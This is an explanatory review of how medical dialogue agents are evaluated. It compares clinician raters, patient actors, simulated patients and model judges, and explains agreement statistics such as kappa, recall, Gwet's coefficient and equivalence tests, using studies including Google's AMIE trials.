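# Evaluating medical dialogue agents: clinician raters compared with simulated patients and model judges

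## What is being tested, and what a simulation replaces

A medical dialogue agent is an AI system that converses about health with a patient or someone acting on the patient's behalf. The best known are general chatbots. *What Patients Are Really Looking for When They Turn to AI* (Sim, 2026) describes how patients use them to research symptoms, understand test results and look into treatments. Agents built for clinics do narrower jobs. Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), for example, takes a patient's history by text chat some days before an appointment and passes a summary to the doctor.

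Researchers can test how well a medical dialogue agent works in two broad ways. They can have doctors, nurses or therapists read its conversations with people and score them, or they can have other language models, the type of text-generating system the agent itself runs on, play the patient and do the scoring. Simulation is far cheaper, but how well its results can substitute for clinicians' scores depends on which part of the test it replaces and what the test was for.

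### A consultation about chest pain

Suppose a 52-year-old woman types to an agent that she has had chest pain since yesterday. Five days ago she started taking doxycycline, an antibiotic, for a skin condition. Doxycycline capsules can lodge in the gullet and burn it, causing pain behind the breastbone that gets sharper on swallowing. She does not mention the capsules because she associates them only with her skin, but she will tell the agent about them at once if it asks whether she has started any new medicine. She also does not mention that she is frightened because her father died of a heart attack at about her age.

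The agent needs to ask about new medicines as part of taking a history. It also needs to ask about breathlessness, sweating and pain spreading to the arm or jaw, and to tell the patient plainly when to call an ambulance, because a dangerous cause is still possible even when a harmless one is likely. Its manner should neither terrify her nor reassure her so much that she ignores the pain.

Now take the same case as a licensing-exam question. A 52-year-old woman on doxycycline has had a day of pain behind the breastbone, worse on swallowing, with a normal heart tracing; what is the most likely diagnosis? The question's writer has already asked about her medicines and selected the relevant facts, and there is no patient to advise or frighten. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) lists history-taking, communicating uncertainty and deciding on incomplete information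 among the skills that written exams leave out. Manner is hard to judge even from a single realistic exchange. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), online participants discussed invented scenarios with widely used chatbots, and weaknesses in structure and sensitivity became clearer as the conversations went on.

Current models diagnose much less accurately in conversation than when they are given the full case. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,000 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models diagnosed each case once after reading it in full and once starting from a single sentence, when they had to question a simulated patient and order tests. Every model did worse in conversation, by 24.8 to 36.5 percentage points. GPT-6 Luna ranked first on the full cases, with 83.9% of its diagnoses at least partly right, but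 third in conversation, with 47.4%, so choosing a model by its full-case score would not have selected the best one for conversation.

To test whether the trouble was in the questions or the reasoning, the same researchers had the other models diagnose from the transcripts of the best questioner, GLM 5.3 Flash. The accuracy of the three weakest models rose from 22–26% to 45–48%, so poor questioning accounts for much of the loss. The best questioner has this weakness too, because even with its transcripts, every model scored well below its own result on the full cases.

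Some of the drop in such experiments comes from how the researchers build the conversation. Sangwon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation*, turned neurosurgery board questions into dialogues for an older model, GPT-4o, and its free-text diagnoses fell from 78.4% correct to 30.3%. But 73.1% of those questions contained findings such as scans and examination results, which a patient cannot be expected to recite. When the researchers added a second source that the model could query for these findings, accuracy rose to 61.8%, which reversed about two thirds of the drop.

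An agent can also reach the correct diagnosis through a poor consultation. For *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote 333 cases, each with a list of topics that the agent must raise and actions that it must take. A topic counts only if the agent asks about it, not if the patient volunteers the information. Claude Opus 5 named the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases but met every requirement in only 29.4%. Missed actions lowered the second figure more than missed questions did. The model raised 89.9% of the required topics on average but completed all the required actions in only 44.1% of cases. Still, an agent that guessed "irritated gullet" without asking the woman about medicines would get full marks in an exam but would rightly fail here.

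### Who plays the patient and who keeps the score

To test a conversation, researchers have to fill two roles. Somebody must be the patient, and somebody must rate what the agent did.

The patient may be a real patient, a patient actor, or a simulated patient, which is a language model instructed to play one. Patient actors are trained to play a patient from a script, and medical schools call them standardised patients. *MedPI* (2026) notes that medicine has traditionally judged clinical performance with standardised patients and structured scoring sheets, rather than by test scores alone.

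The rater may be a clinician or a model judge, which is a language model that scores another system's output ("LLM-as-a-judge"). A jury is a group of model judges whose scores researchers combine by vote or average. Clinicians and model judges usually work from a rubric, a set of written criteria. The criteria may be general ("explains the next step clearly") or specific to one case ("asks about new medicines"). Rubrics can be very large. *Dissecting HealthBench* reports that HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations, has 48,562 criteria from 262 physicians.

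Since either role can go to a person or to a model, there are four possible designs.

Using people as both patients and raters gives the closest look at real care. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 patients of a Boston primary care practice chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care visit. A physician watched every chat live, ready to stop it, and three clinicians later rated the conversations. They also rated the diagnoses and treatment plans from AMIE and the patients' own doctors, without knowing which came from which. In a study like this, the woman with chest pain, her capsules and her fear would all be real, and an experienced reader would notice if the agent reassured her too soon.

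A real patient might never get into the study. Clinic staff first screened out anyone who needed emergency care, and the researchers then excluded patients with mental-health complaints, a known pregnancy or a primary language other than English. Recruitment was slow enough that they doubled the payment from $25 to $50. A real patient also talks to the agent only once, so researchers can't rerun the conversation to see what a different question would have brought out.

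Patient actors solve the rewinding problem because the actor holds back the detail about doxycycline every time, for every agent. However, Elhilali, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Based Patient Simulation to Foster Communication Skills*, note that actors are costly, pose logistical problems and cannot cover the full range of social backgrounds. Brodeur and colleagues add that a script does not fully capture real patients' anxiety and uneven health literacy.

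A model judge can also score conversations with real people. Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Authority*, a review of model judges in healthcare, describe a study in which four models rated 859 text-based counselling sessions between human counsellors and their clients. A model judge can rate sessions in the same way when an agent takes the counsellor's place. The woman is still a real patient, and the judge can check a whole archive of chats for whether the agent asked about new medicines. In one study of record summaries, a model judge took 22 seconds per rating and a physician took ten minutes. The judge may be wrong about whether the agent's reassurance went too far. In the studies under review, model judges matched clinicians best on concrete criteria such as factual accuracy and less well on empathy and harm.

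The reverse arrangement pairs a simulated patient with clinician raters, who often rate only a sample of the conversations. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) used a simulated patient to press agents for unwarranted treatment, and clinicians then labelled 95 of the recorded conversations. A clinician reading the chest-pain transcript would catch the hasty reassurance, but careful reading cannot correct for the simulated patient's mistakes. If the patient volunteers the doxycycline in its first reply, the transcript looks like a decent consultation, and the clinician cannot tell whether the agent would have asked about it.

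*State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) names oversharing and too little variety in behaviour as the most frequent problems with simulated patients. Ravenda and colleagues instructed their simulated patients to answer only what the agent asked, reasoning that a talkative patient would turn the conversation back into a written case. Instructions are less effective at increasing variety. Across 17 models, *The Average Patient* (2026) found 1.5 to 11 times less variation among simulated psychiatric patients than among real respondents with the same total score on a questionnaire. A hundred simulated women with chest pain may therefore behave like only a handful of different patients.

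With models in both roles, researchers can run the chest-pain case a thousand times, change one detail and count how often the agent asks the right question. A study of real patients could not hold everything else fixed. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) gives an example with two versions of the same simulated patient. The agent settled on vague stomach complaints when the version with low health literacy talked about "eating too much salt", but asked the key question about breathlessness when the more literate version first mentioned rapid weight gain and swelling.

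When models act as both patient and judge, their errors can compound. If the simulated patient overshares and the judge then credits the agent with having covered medicines, the score rises with no visible sign of error. One model may also hold several roles. In KlinikeBench, GPT-5.4-mini was both the patient and the judge of history-taking. In Hx2Dx, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite played the patient, graded the diagnoses and was one of the seven models under test. It finished fourth, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism, but a ranking alone cannot rule it out. Fang and colleagues tried other models as patient and as judge on 50 of their cases. The order of the agents stayed broadly the same, although the top-ranked agent sometimes changed.

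A model that replaces the patient and a model that replaces the rater therefore need separate checks, because good results for one are no evidence about the other. *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of agents that explain hospital discharge instructions, checked both. Physicians rated how believably the simulated patient behaved, and the researchers compared the model judge's scores with physicians' scores.

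Choosing among the four designs usually involves a trade-off between clinical fidelity and scalability. Clinical fidelity is how closely a test's patients, conversations and scores match those of real care. Scalability is how cheaply and quickly researchers can repeat the test over more conversations, models and versions. Replacing the patient or the rater makes a test more scalable, but each reduces a different aspect of fidelity, so it matters which one a study replaced.

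### Validity and reliability

A test is valid if it measures what its makers want to measure. It is reliable if it gives the same score again when nothing relevant has changed. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that a score's meaning depends on the ability being tested, the tasks used to elicit it and the scoring method, and that medical benchmarks often leave the ability undefined.

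The exam version of the chest-pain case is about as reliable as a test can be, because it has one right answer and any marker will give the same mark on any day. It may also be a valid test of medical knowledge, but it has no validity as a test of history-taking because it involves none, and adding ten thousand similar questions would not help. Validity depends more on how a test is used than on the test itself. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the evidence that this matters in practice. In its trial with 1,298 members of the public, neither exam questions nor simulated users predicted how people fared with the same models.

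A model that gives the same answer every time can still be wrong. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, gave GPT-5.2 fifty short notes like those a telephone triage nurse writes, ten times each, and had it choose one of five levels of urgency. It chose the right level all ten times on 28 notes and the same wrong level all ten times on another 12. Its answers varied on the other 10, so a check of repeatability alone would have passed 40 of the 50.

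Those figures describe a system giving advice, but a model judge can fail in the same way. A judge that ticks "asked about medicines" whenever the word doxycycline appears in the transcript will tick it on every run, so running it again will not expose the fault. Comparing its ticks with those of clinicians who read the same transcript will expose it.

Unreliability does limit validity, however. If an agent's score varies by ten points from one run to the next, a single run is a poor measure of the agent, even if the cases are good.

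### Why one round of testing is not enough

Language models do not always give the same output for the same input. The woman could send the same first message on two days and be asked about new medicines on only one. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) tested fourteen commercial deployments of current models with repeated prompts. None gave the same output each time for every prompt, and twelve changed at least one verdict. The task was assessing documents. Outputs can vary more in a conversation, because each reply shapes the next.

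Small changes in how a patient comes across add to this. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared models with physicians on triage cases that differed only in the patient's gender or tone, and the models' recommendations shifted more than the physicians' did. One conversation per case is therefore a small sample. KlinikeBench ran each model once per case, and its top two, Claude Opus 5 at 29.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 28.8%, differ by two consultations out of 333, which is too small a gap to justify preferring one to the other.

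The models also go out of date. *Beyond GPT-4*, a commentary on using language models to improve clinical guidelines, points out that clinical research takes years while model development takes months. AMIE's clinic study ran from April to November 2025 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by September 2026 Fang and colleagues were testing Gemini 3.8 Flash. Janiszewski and colleagues wanted to compare their triage system with two earlier ones, but the models used in both original studies had been retired, so they had to rerun the old methods on a newer model. Clinicians' ratings of a retired model remain accurate for that model, but a clinic can't learn from them whether the replacement will ask the woman about her capsules.

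## How agreement between a model judge and clinicians is measured

A clinic that retests its agent with every new model may want a model judge to do the scoring. To test whether the judge's scores can replace clinicians' scores, researchers have clinicians and the judge score the same conversations, called a double-rated set. They then summarize the comparison with one or two statistics. The choice of statistic matters because the same judge can look excellent on one and dangerous on another.

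### One hundred conversations

Suppose clinicians and a model judge label the same 100 conversations as safe or unsafe. The clinicians label 10 unsafe. The judge labels 5 unsafe, 4 of which are among the clinicians' 10.

| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clinicians: unsafe** | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| **Clinicians: safe** | 1 | 89 | 90 |
| **Total** | 5 | 95 | 100 |

Percentage agreement is the share of conversations that the model judge and the clinicians labelled the same way, here (4 + 89) / 100 = 93%. But 89 of those 93 matches are conversations both labelled safe, and a judge that labelled every conversation safe would still agree with the clinicians 90% of the time.

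Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As McHugh explains in an article on rater reliability, the statistician Jacob Cohen reasoned that raters who are merely guessing will sometimes make the same guess, and that a measure of reliability should subtract those coincidences:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement comes from the totals in the table. The clinicians label 10% of conversations unsafe and the judge labels 5% unsafe. If their labels were independent, both would label 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of conversations unsafe and 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% safe, so they would agree on 86%. Kappa is then (0.93 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) = 0.50, which is halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The judge that labels everything safe has a kappa of 0.

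Researchers also need recall, the share of truly bad outputs that a rater catches, because neither of these numbers measures how many dangerous conversations the judge missed. Here the judge agreed with clinicians 93% of the time but missed six of the ten dangerous conversations, so its recall was 4 / 10 = 40%.

Chen, Wen and Zulkernine (2025), in *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*, used a model to look for false statements in 100 summaries of patients' health questions. Human annotators found false statements in 10 of the summaries, and the model's accuracy was 93%. The paper reports a sensitivity (also called recall) of 65%, but this averages the model's scores on the false summaries and the clean ones. The model raised no false alarms, so it scored 100% on the clean summaries and must have scored 30% on the false ones, catching only 3 of the 10.

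Recall is uncertain with so few unsafe conversations. Four out of ten is compatible with a true recall of anywhere from about 17% to 69%, so a double-rated set needs many unsafe conversations, not just a large total.

Kappa can't replace recall, because it counts a missed unsafe conversation and a false alarm equally. A second judge might catch nine of the ten unsafe conversations but also flag 12 safe ones. Its agreement would drop to 87% and its kappa would be 0.51, almost the same as the first judge's, but it would miss one unsafe conversation instead of six. If a clinician is going to review whatever the judge flags, the second judge is better.

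A judge may also have poor recall only because its cut-off for flagging a conversation is too high. If it gives each conversation a danger score from 0 to 100 instead of a yes or no, researchers can check this with the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the rate of false alarms at every possible cut-off. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe conversation gets a higher danger score than a randomly chosen safe one, counting ties as half. In this example there are 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs. An area of 1 means the judge ordered every pair correctly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A judge with an area of 0.95 and a recall of 40% probably just needs a lower cut-off. If the area were 0.6, a cut-off low enough to catch most of the unsafe conversations would give clinicians too many false alarms.

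### What rare events do to kappa

The same percentage agreement can correspond to very different kappas, depending on how common each label is. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a study of answers to patients' questions about surgery, reports 93.1% agreement with physicians, almost exactly the figure in the worked example, but a kappa of 0.852. The kappa formula implies that chance agreement in this study was only about 53%, so its observed agreement was much further above chance than in the worked example.

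When nearly every item gets the same label, kappa can become meaningless. In *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), two model judges graded 83 answers from a system that almost always failed. Each judge passed one answer, and the kappa of −0.012 implies that they passed different ones and agreed on the other 81. If they had passed the same answer, kappa would have been 1.

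This is a problem for safety tests because dangerous conversations are usually rare. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to kappa for this reason. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) switched to Gwet's coefficient, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as small, rather than large, when a label is very rare. That avoids the strange results, but it also gives overly high scores to judges that rarely flag anything. For the hundred conversations above, chance agreement drops from 86% to 14% and the coefficient is 0.92, even though the judge missed six of the ten dangerous conversations.

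Pakull and colleagues' own results show the same conflict. They had judges look for harmful errors in letters explaining treatment recommendations to cancer patients, and recall ranged from 0.13 to 0.90. The judge with the highest recall raised so many false alarms that it had the lowest Gwet's coefficient, 0.517, so anyone choosing a safety filter by the coefficient alone would have rejected it.

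Agreement and kappa sometimes differ partly because they are calculated on different items. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 model judges on pairs of general chatbot answers, and judges with about 85% agreement had a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance agreement explains only part of this gap. If the three labels (A is better, B is better, tie) were used about equally, chance agreement would be about a third and kappa about 0.78. But the agreement figure leaves out the pairs that people called a tie, and the kappa apparently includes them. It helps to check that two statistics cover the same items before interpreting the difference between them.

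### Scores on a scale

Many rubrics ask for a score from 1 to 5 instead of a verdict. Ordinary kappa is a poor fit, because it counts a 4 against a 5 as just as bad a disagreement as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / weighted disagreement expected by chance)

Weighted kappa is the statistic to use when near misses between the judge's scores and the clinicians' deserve some credit. The usual weights are quadratic, so a disagreement counts by the square of its size. A one-point difference counts as 1, a two-point difference as 4 and a four-point difference as 16.

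Correlation measures whether the conversations that clinicians score higher also get higher scores from the judge. Pearson's correlation is the covariance of the two sets of scores (how far they rise and fall together) divided by the product of their standard deviations. Spearman's correlation is the same calculation on the scores' ranks. Both run from −1 to 1, and neither changes if the judge adds a point to every score.

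Suppose clinicians give equal numbers of 1s, 2s, 3s and 4s, and the judge scores every conversation exactly one point higher. Percentage agreement is 0%, and kappa is −0.23, which is worse than chance. Quadratic weighted kappa is 0.71, and the correlation is a perfect 1. All four figures are correct, but reporting only one would give a misleading picture of the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review of 134 studies, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) advise readers to interpret agreement and correlation separately when comparing studies.

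Researchers can also define agreement more loosely. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), which tests a system for writing up rare diseases, counts a clinician and a judge as agreeing if their scores are within two points on a ten-point scale. Two raters who picked whole-number scores from 6 to 10 at random would agree by that rule 76% of the time.

### Right order, wrong level

A model judge that scores everything one point higher than clinicians do can still be used to compare agents, but not to check them against a fixed passing score. Suppose clinicians would give one agent an average of 3.1 and another 3.6, and the judge gives them 4.1 and 4.6. A clinic comparing the two will pick the right one, because the extra point cancels out. But if the clinic releases any agent that averages at least 4, it will release both, even though clinicians would have scored both below 4.

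*CliniCIRCA* (2026), a system that summarises mental-health records, uses a judge of this kind. The judge reported an average of 4.3 more errors per summary than a human annotator confirmed, but its ranking of the summaries by number of errors was similar to the annotator's (Spearman correlation 0.768). Pearson's correlation was only 0.511, largely because of one summary in which the judge counted 100 errors and the annotator confirmed 5. The paper recommends using the judge's ranking and ignoring its error counts.

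This works only if the judge inflates every agent's scores by about the same amount. If it favours long answers and one agent writes longer ones, the extra points no longer cancel out and the ranking can change. Scores can also cluster at the top of the scale, where a good agent and a very good one both get 5. Pakull and colleagues think that a biased judge may still rank versions of a model consistently, as long as the test stays the same and researchers report the bias. *MATRI* (2026), which describes an assistant for maternal health, used a judge to compare versions during development and clinicians for the final assessment of safety.

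### How well clinicians agree with each other

A model judge's kappa with clinicians is best compared with the kappa between clinicians on the same items, because clinicians don't agree perfectly with each other either. Textbook scales would call a kappa of 0.50 "moderate", as they do anything from 0.41 to 0.60, but they don't account for how hard the task is.

Agreement among clinicians can vary a lot between criteria within one study. When Pakull and colleagues had four clinicians compare pairs of discharge summaries, their agreement (Gwet's coefficient) was 0.51 on which summary was more complete and 0.93 on which one a human had written. A model judge whose agreement with clinicians was 0.45 on both criteria would be nearly as good as another clinician on completeness and far worse on authorship. Pooling the criteria would hide this difference. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance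 Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a jury's kappa with clinicians was 0.74 overall but ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 on individual criteria.

Matching the median of four clinicians is easier than matching a single clinician, because the median smooths out individual quirks. A judge can therefore agree with the median more closely than the clinicians agree with each other, without being a better rater than any of them. A fairer method is to leave out one clinician at a time and compare both that clinician and the judge with the rest.

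Discussion between raters has the opposite effect, because it makes clinicians look more alike than they were at the start. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), Rwandan clinicians scored answers separately and then discussed any difference of more than one point. If clinicians barely agree with each other, matching them is little evidence that a judge is good, and the problem is probably in the rubric.

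### Showing that a difference is small

Researchers often want to claim that a judge scores the same as clinicians. Finding no statistically significant difference does not establish this, though it is commonly mistaken for proof. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner point out in *Beyond “non-significant” results* that there may be no meaningful difference, or the sample may be too small or too noisy to detect one.

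Suppose a judge scores 20 conversations an average of 0.3 points higher than clinicians do, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1 point. The 95% confidence interval for the mean difference runs from about −0.17 to 0.77. It includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but the judge could easily be too generous by half a point or more. Rating fewer conversations widens the interval, so a study can find "no difference" just by using a small sample.

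In an equivalence test, researchers fix a margin in advance and claim equivalence only if the data show that the difference lies inside it. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting the margin at the smallest difference that would matter and running two one-sided tests, one to rule out differences below the lower bound and one to rule out differences above the upper bound. With a margin of 0.2 points either way, the 20 conversations don't establish equivalence, because the interval extends far beyond 0.2. If 2,000 conversations gave an average difference of 0.05, the interval would be about 0.01 to 0.09. That difference would be statistically significant, but the judge would still be equivalent for practical purposes.

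Williams and colleagues used this margin of 0.2 points on a five-point scale. For the odds of a higher score, they required the ratio between judge and clinicians to be between 0.80 and 1.25. Claude's ratio was 0.88, with a 95% credible interval from 0.71 to 1.08. By the mistaken reasoning above, Claude would have passed because the interval includes 1, which means no difference. It failed the equivalence test because the interval extends below 0.80.

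Researchers have to set the equivalence margin before comparing scores, because almost any judge is equivalent to clinicians if the margin is wide enough. Even when the averages are equivalent, the judge may disagree with clinicians on individual conversations. A judge that scores half the conversations a point too high and the other half a point too low has the same average as the clinicians.

### Whose verdict counts

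All of these statistics compare the judge with "the clinicians", so when clinicians disagree, someone has to decide how to combine their ratings. Suppose two doctors read the hundred conversations in the earlier example. The ten unsafe conversations are those that at least one doctor flagged. Both doctors flagged five of these, including all four that the judge flagged. If a conversation counts as unsafe only when both doctors flagged it, the judge's recall rises from 40% to 80% and its kappa from 0.50 to 0.79, even though its verdicts are the same.

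Pakull and colleagues applied the stricter standard to their patient letters, counting a serious error if either of two oncologists had marked one, because missing an error is worse than checking a sound passage twice. They used the experts' median for scores on a scale and the majority's choice for comparisons between two texts.

The easiest standard to meet is agreement with at least one expert. Li and colleagues cite a judge that scored 0.83 on this measure but only 0.51 for agreement with the majority of experts. The figures come from another part of Chen and colleagues' study, in which GPT-4 and four medical experts compared 246 pairs of summaries and chose the better one or called a tie. All four experts agreed on only about 19% of the pairs, so more than one answer usually counted as a match. If the judge and all four experts had picked at random among the three options, the judge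 would have matched at least one expert 80% of the time.

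## Clinician raters and patient actors as the reference standard

Comparing a model judge with clinicians assumes that the clinicians' ratings are worth matching. The most careful studies collect those ratings using the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), an exam from medical schools.

*Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), the preprint that introduced AMIE, describes how students in an OSCE rotate through a series of timed stations, often eight to twelve. At each station, a patient actor plays a scripted case while the student completes a task such as taking a history or making a diagnosis. A trained examiner watches and scores the student against a prepared checklist or marking scheme. For the woman with chest pain, the checklist could include asking about new medicines.

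### Google's AMIE study

*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature*) reports a study in which Google's researchers used this format to compare AMIE with doctors. Twenty patient actors played 159 scripted cases from Canada, India and the United Kingdom. An actor went through each case twice in text chats of at most 20 minutes, once with AMIE and once with one of 20 primary care doctors, in random order and without knowing which was which. Afterwards, AMIE and the doctor each ranked three to ten possible diagnoses and proposed tests, treatment and follow-up.

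The actors then rated the conversation on 26 points, such as politeness and whether they felt listened to. Three specialists per case, from the matching specialty and region, rated 32 points covering history-taking, diagnosis, the management plan and empathy. Many of the questions came from a practical exam run by the UK's Royal College of Physicians and from a questionnaire that British doctors give their patients. Like OSCE examiners, the specialists had the correct diagnosis and notes on the ideal investigations, but they did not know which transcript was AMIE's. The researchers used the majority view on whether a diagnosis was right and the median rating for everything else.

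The specialists rated AMIE, which then ran on PaLM 2, a 2023 model, significantly higher than the doctors on 30 of 32 criteria, and the patient actors did so on 25 of 26. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses was more likely to include the right one, however many entries the researchers counted. The doctors listed only about five diagnoses on average, which put them at a disadvantage when more entries counted, but AMIE was also more accurate when only the top diagnosis counted. AMIE and the doctors did not differ significantly in the specialists' ratings of whether their advice to seek in-person or video care was appropriate, or of how often they made things up.

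The researchers also had AMIE make diagnoses from transcripts of the doctors' conversations. These diagnoses were about as accurate as those from its own conversations, and more accurate than the doctors'. AMIE therefore seems to have been about as good as the doctors at getting information from the actors, and better at interpreting it. A model graded the diagnoses in this comparison, but its grades closely matched the specialists' on the main results.

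### What the study could not settle

The most serious limitation is that the doctors had to work by text chat. They had two practice sessions, but doctors do not normally take a history this way, and Tu and colleagues warn against treating the study as representative of ordinary practice or telemedicine. AMIE's replies were also longer and more structured than the doctors', which may have made it seem more caring, as if it had spent more time on the patient. According to the preprint, the difference in style also limited the blinding, since specialists might be able to guess which transcript was AMIE's.

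The patients were also unusual. They were played by medical students, junior doctors and nurse practitioners, who, the preprint acknowledges, may have described their symptoms with more structure and detail than many patients would. Their training also makes them poor judges of whether the public would find an explanation easy to follow. Doctors in primary care spend most of their effort ruling disease out, but nearly all of the test cases involved a disease, so an agent that diagnosed one in every patient would lose few marks.

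Later AMIE studies extended the format. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), the actors uploaded skin photos, lab results and ECGs during the chat. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* had the actors return for a second and third visit, about two days apart, to test whether AMIE adjusted its plans. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) added nurse practitioners and physician assistants as a comparison group. Brodeur and colleagues have since replaced the actors with real clinic patients.

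*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addressed the problem of text chat by using video. Ten doctors and a newer version of AMIE consulted with 15 professional patient actors across 100 cases. Clinicians rated AMIE as good as the doctors or better on history-taking, diagnosis, management and physical examination. The actors preferred how AMIE assessed and explained their condition, but preferred the doctors for rapport and partnership. In the text study, actors had favoured AMIE on almost everything. We would expect this shift if text chat had held the doctors back, although the AI, cases and doctors also differed between the two studies. The doctors may still have been at some disadvantage on video, because the researchers asked them to keep their cameras off to match AMIE, which had no face.

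Video also shows a limit of patient actors. An actor can wince when pressing on a sore abdomen or let one arm drift downwards, but cannot produce a rash. Nagda and colleagues sorted physical signs into those actors could portray realistically and those they could not, and left out skin conditions altogether.

### Small panels and home-made rubrics

Few studies are this thorough. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies in which people rated health-related output from language models, nearly always including ChatGPT. By "reliability" they mean whether the output can be trusted, not whether raters give the same score twice. Their counts add up to 47 studies with five or fewer raters, including 22 with only one or two. In 51 studies, all the raters were clinicians from a single specialty.

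Researchers often wrote their own rubrics, and only two studies relied solely on an established instrument. Five did not define their criteria. Studies also used the same terms differently, so "usefulness" could mean relevance, completeness or clarity. Only 12 of the 71 studies assessed whether an answer could cause harm, and just one assessed whether it gave suitable warnings, which matter most in the chest-pain consultation. The limitation the studies reported most often was the raters' subjectivity.

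The size of a panel is a poor guide to the quality of its ratings. *ChatGPT for diabetes education* had five endocrinologists rate ten answers that they knew an AI had written. They rated overall quality on a scale that included "very satisfied" and "satisfied", and the choice between the two depends heavily on the rater's temperament. *Evaluation and comparison of large language model responses to patient questions* also used five specialists, but they rated 90 answers without knowing which model had written them, and the researchers described what each score meant. For example, a 4 for accuracy meant "generally correct with only minor omissions".

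### How often clinicians agree

A better rubric does not guarantee that raters will agree. Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, used 69 publications and a panel of 23 experts to write a standard rubric. It covers ten qualities, including accuracy, safety, empathy and recognition of uncertainty. Raters score each quality on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or mark it as not applicable.

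Fifteen doctors and pharmacists tried it on 250 outputs, with three or four rating each output. The outputs included answers to health questions from Reddit, educational images and videos, answers to pharmacists' training questions, and letters from cancer specialists to family doctors. Depending on the task, two clinicians chose exactly the same response only 30.8% to 53.4% of the time. Combining "agree" with "strongly agree", and the two kinds of disagreement with each other, raised this to between 59.3% and 79.6%. In the remaining fifth to two fifths of comparisons, either one clinician agreed and the other disagreed, or only one of them thought the quality applied.

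Gwet's coefficient ranged from 0.49 to 0.80. This looks more reassuring, but Cornelisse and colleagues used quadratic weights, which count a one-point difference on a four-point scale as eight ninths of a match. The coefficient also excludes the "not applicable" responses, which the percentages include.

These clinicians were better prepared than most raters, because all 15 were investigators on the study and had detailed instructions and, where needed, a meeting to practise using the rubric. Raters without this preparation may well agree less. The clinicians also rated single responses, whereas a whole consultation gives raters more to assess and more chances to disagree.

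### Why they disagree

Carelessness causes some of the disagreement. A doctor reading her thirtieth transcript of the day may miss the line where the agent asked about new medicines, and mark the agent down for not asking. Training will not help much, because she already knows what to look for. Shorter sessions help, and so do more raters, since two tired doctors will rarely miss the same line.

Raters who have read the transcript carefully can still disagree when the criteria are vague. In the AMIE study, raters used a five-point scale to judge how well the doctor elicited the patient's medication history. The scale described only its lowest score, "unsystematic, unpractised, and unprofessional", and its highest, thorough and fluent. Suppose the agent asks the woman with chest pain whether she takes any regular medicines, and she says no because the doxycycline is a short course. One specialist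 might give a 4 because the agent asked about medicines, while another might give a 2 because the question left out short courses.

Adding raters does not solve this, because the resulting average of 3 blends the answers to two different questions. Clearer wording and training do help. Yang and colleagues recommend describing every score level, giving examples and having raters practise before they start. Replacing the scale with specific yes/no questions can also help. According to thenote.app's summary of *A scalable framework*, precise yes/no criteria for answers about metabolic health produced much better agreement than rating scales and more than halved the time needed. A question such as "Did the agent ask about medicines started in the past two weeks?" leaves little room for interpretation, but it is harder to write one like it about whether the agent reassured her too much.

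Clinicians can also disagree because they would treat the patient differently. One good doctor might send any 52-year-old with new chest pain and this family history straight to hospital. Another might be content with a same-day appointment if she has no other warning signs. If the agent recommends the appointment, they will score it differently even if they read carefully and the rubric is clear. Training could make their scores match, but only by making one doctor's practice the rule. That is reasonable if a guideline settles the matter. Otherwise it hides a real difference of opinion, as can also happen when raters discuss their scores until they agree, like the Rwandan clinicians in Williams and colleagues' study. Recruiting more raters won't remove the difference, but it will measure it. If 12 out of 20 doctors would have sent her to hospital, that split is worth reporting.

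It is hard to tell how much each cause contributes. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examined this using physicians' ratings from OpenAI's collection of health conversations. Differences between physicians and between criteria each explained only a small share of the disagreement, while most of the variation, 81.8%, lay in the individual cases. This is evidence against blaming a few harsh raters or a few badly written criteria, though it does not rule out slips that all the physicians make equally often.

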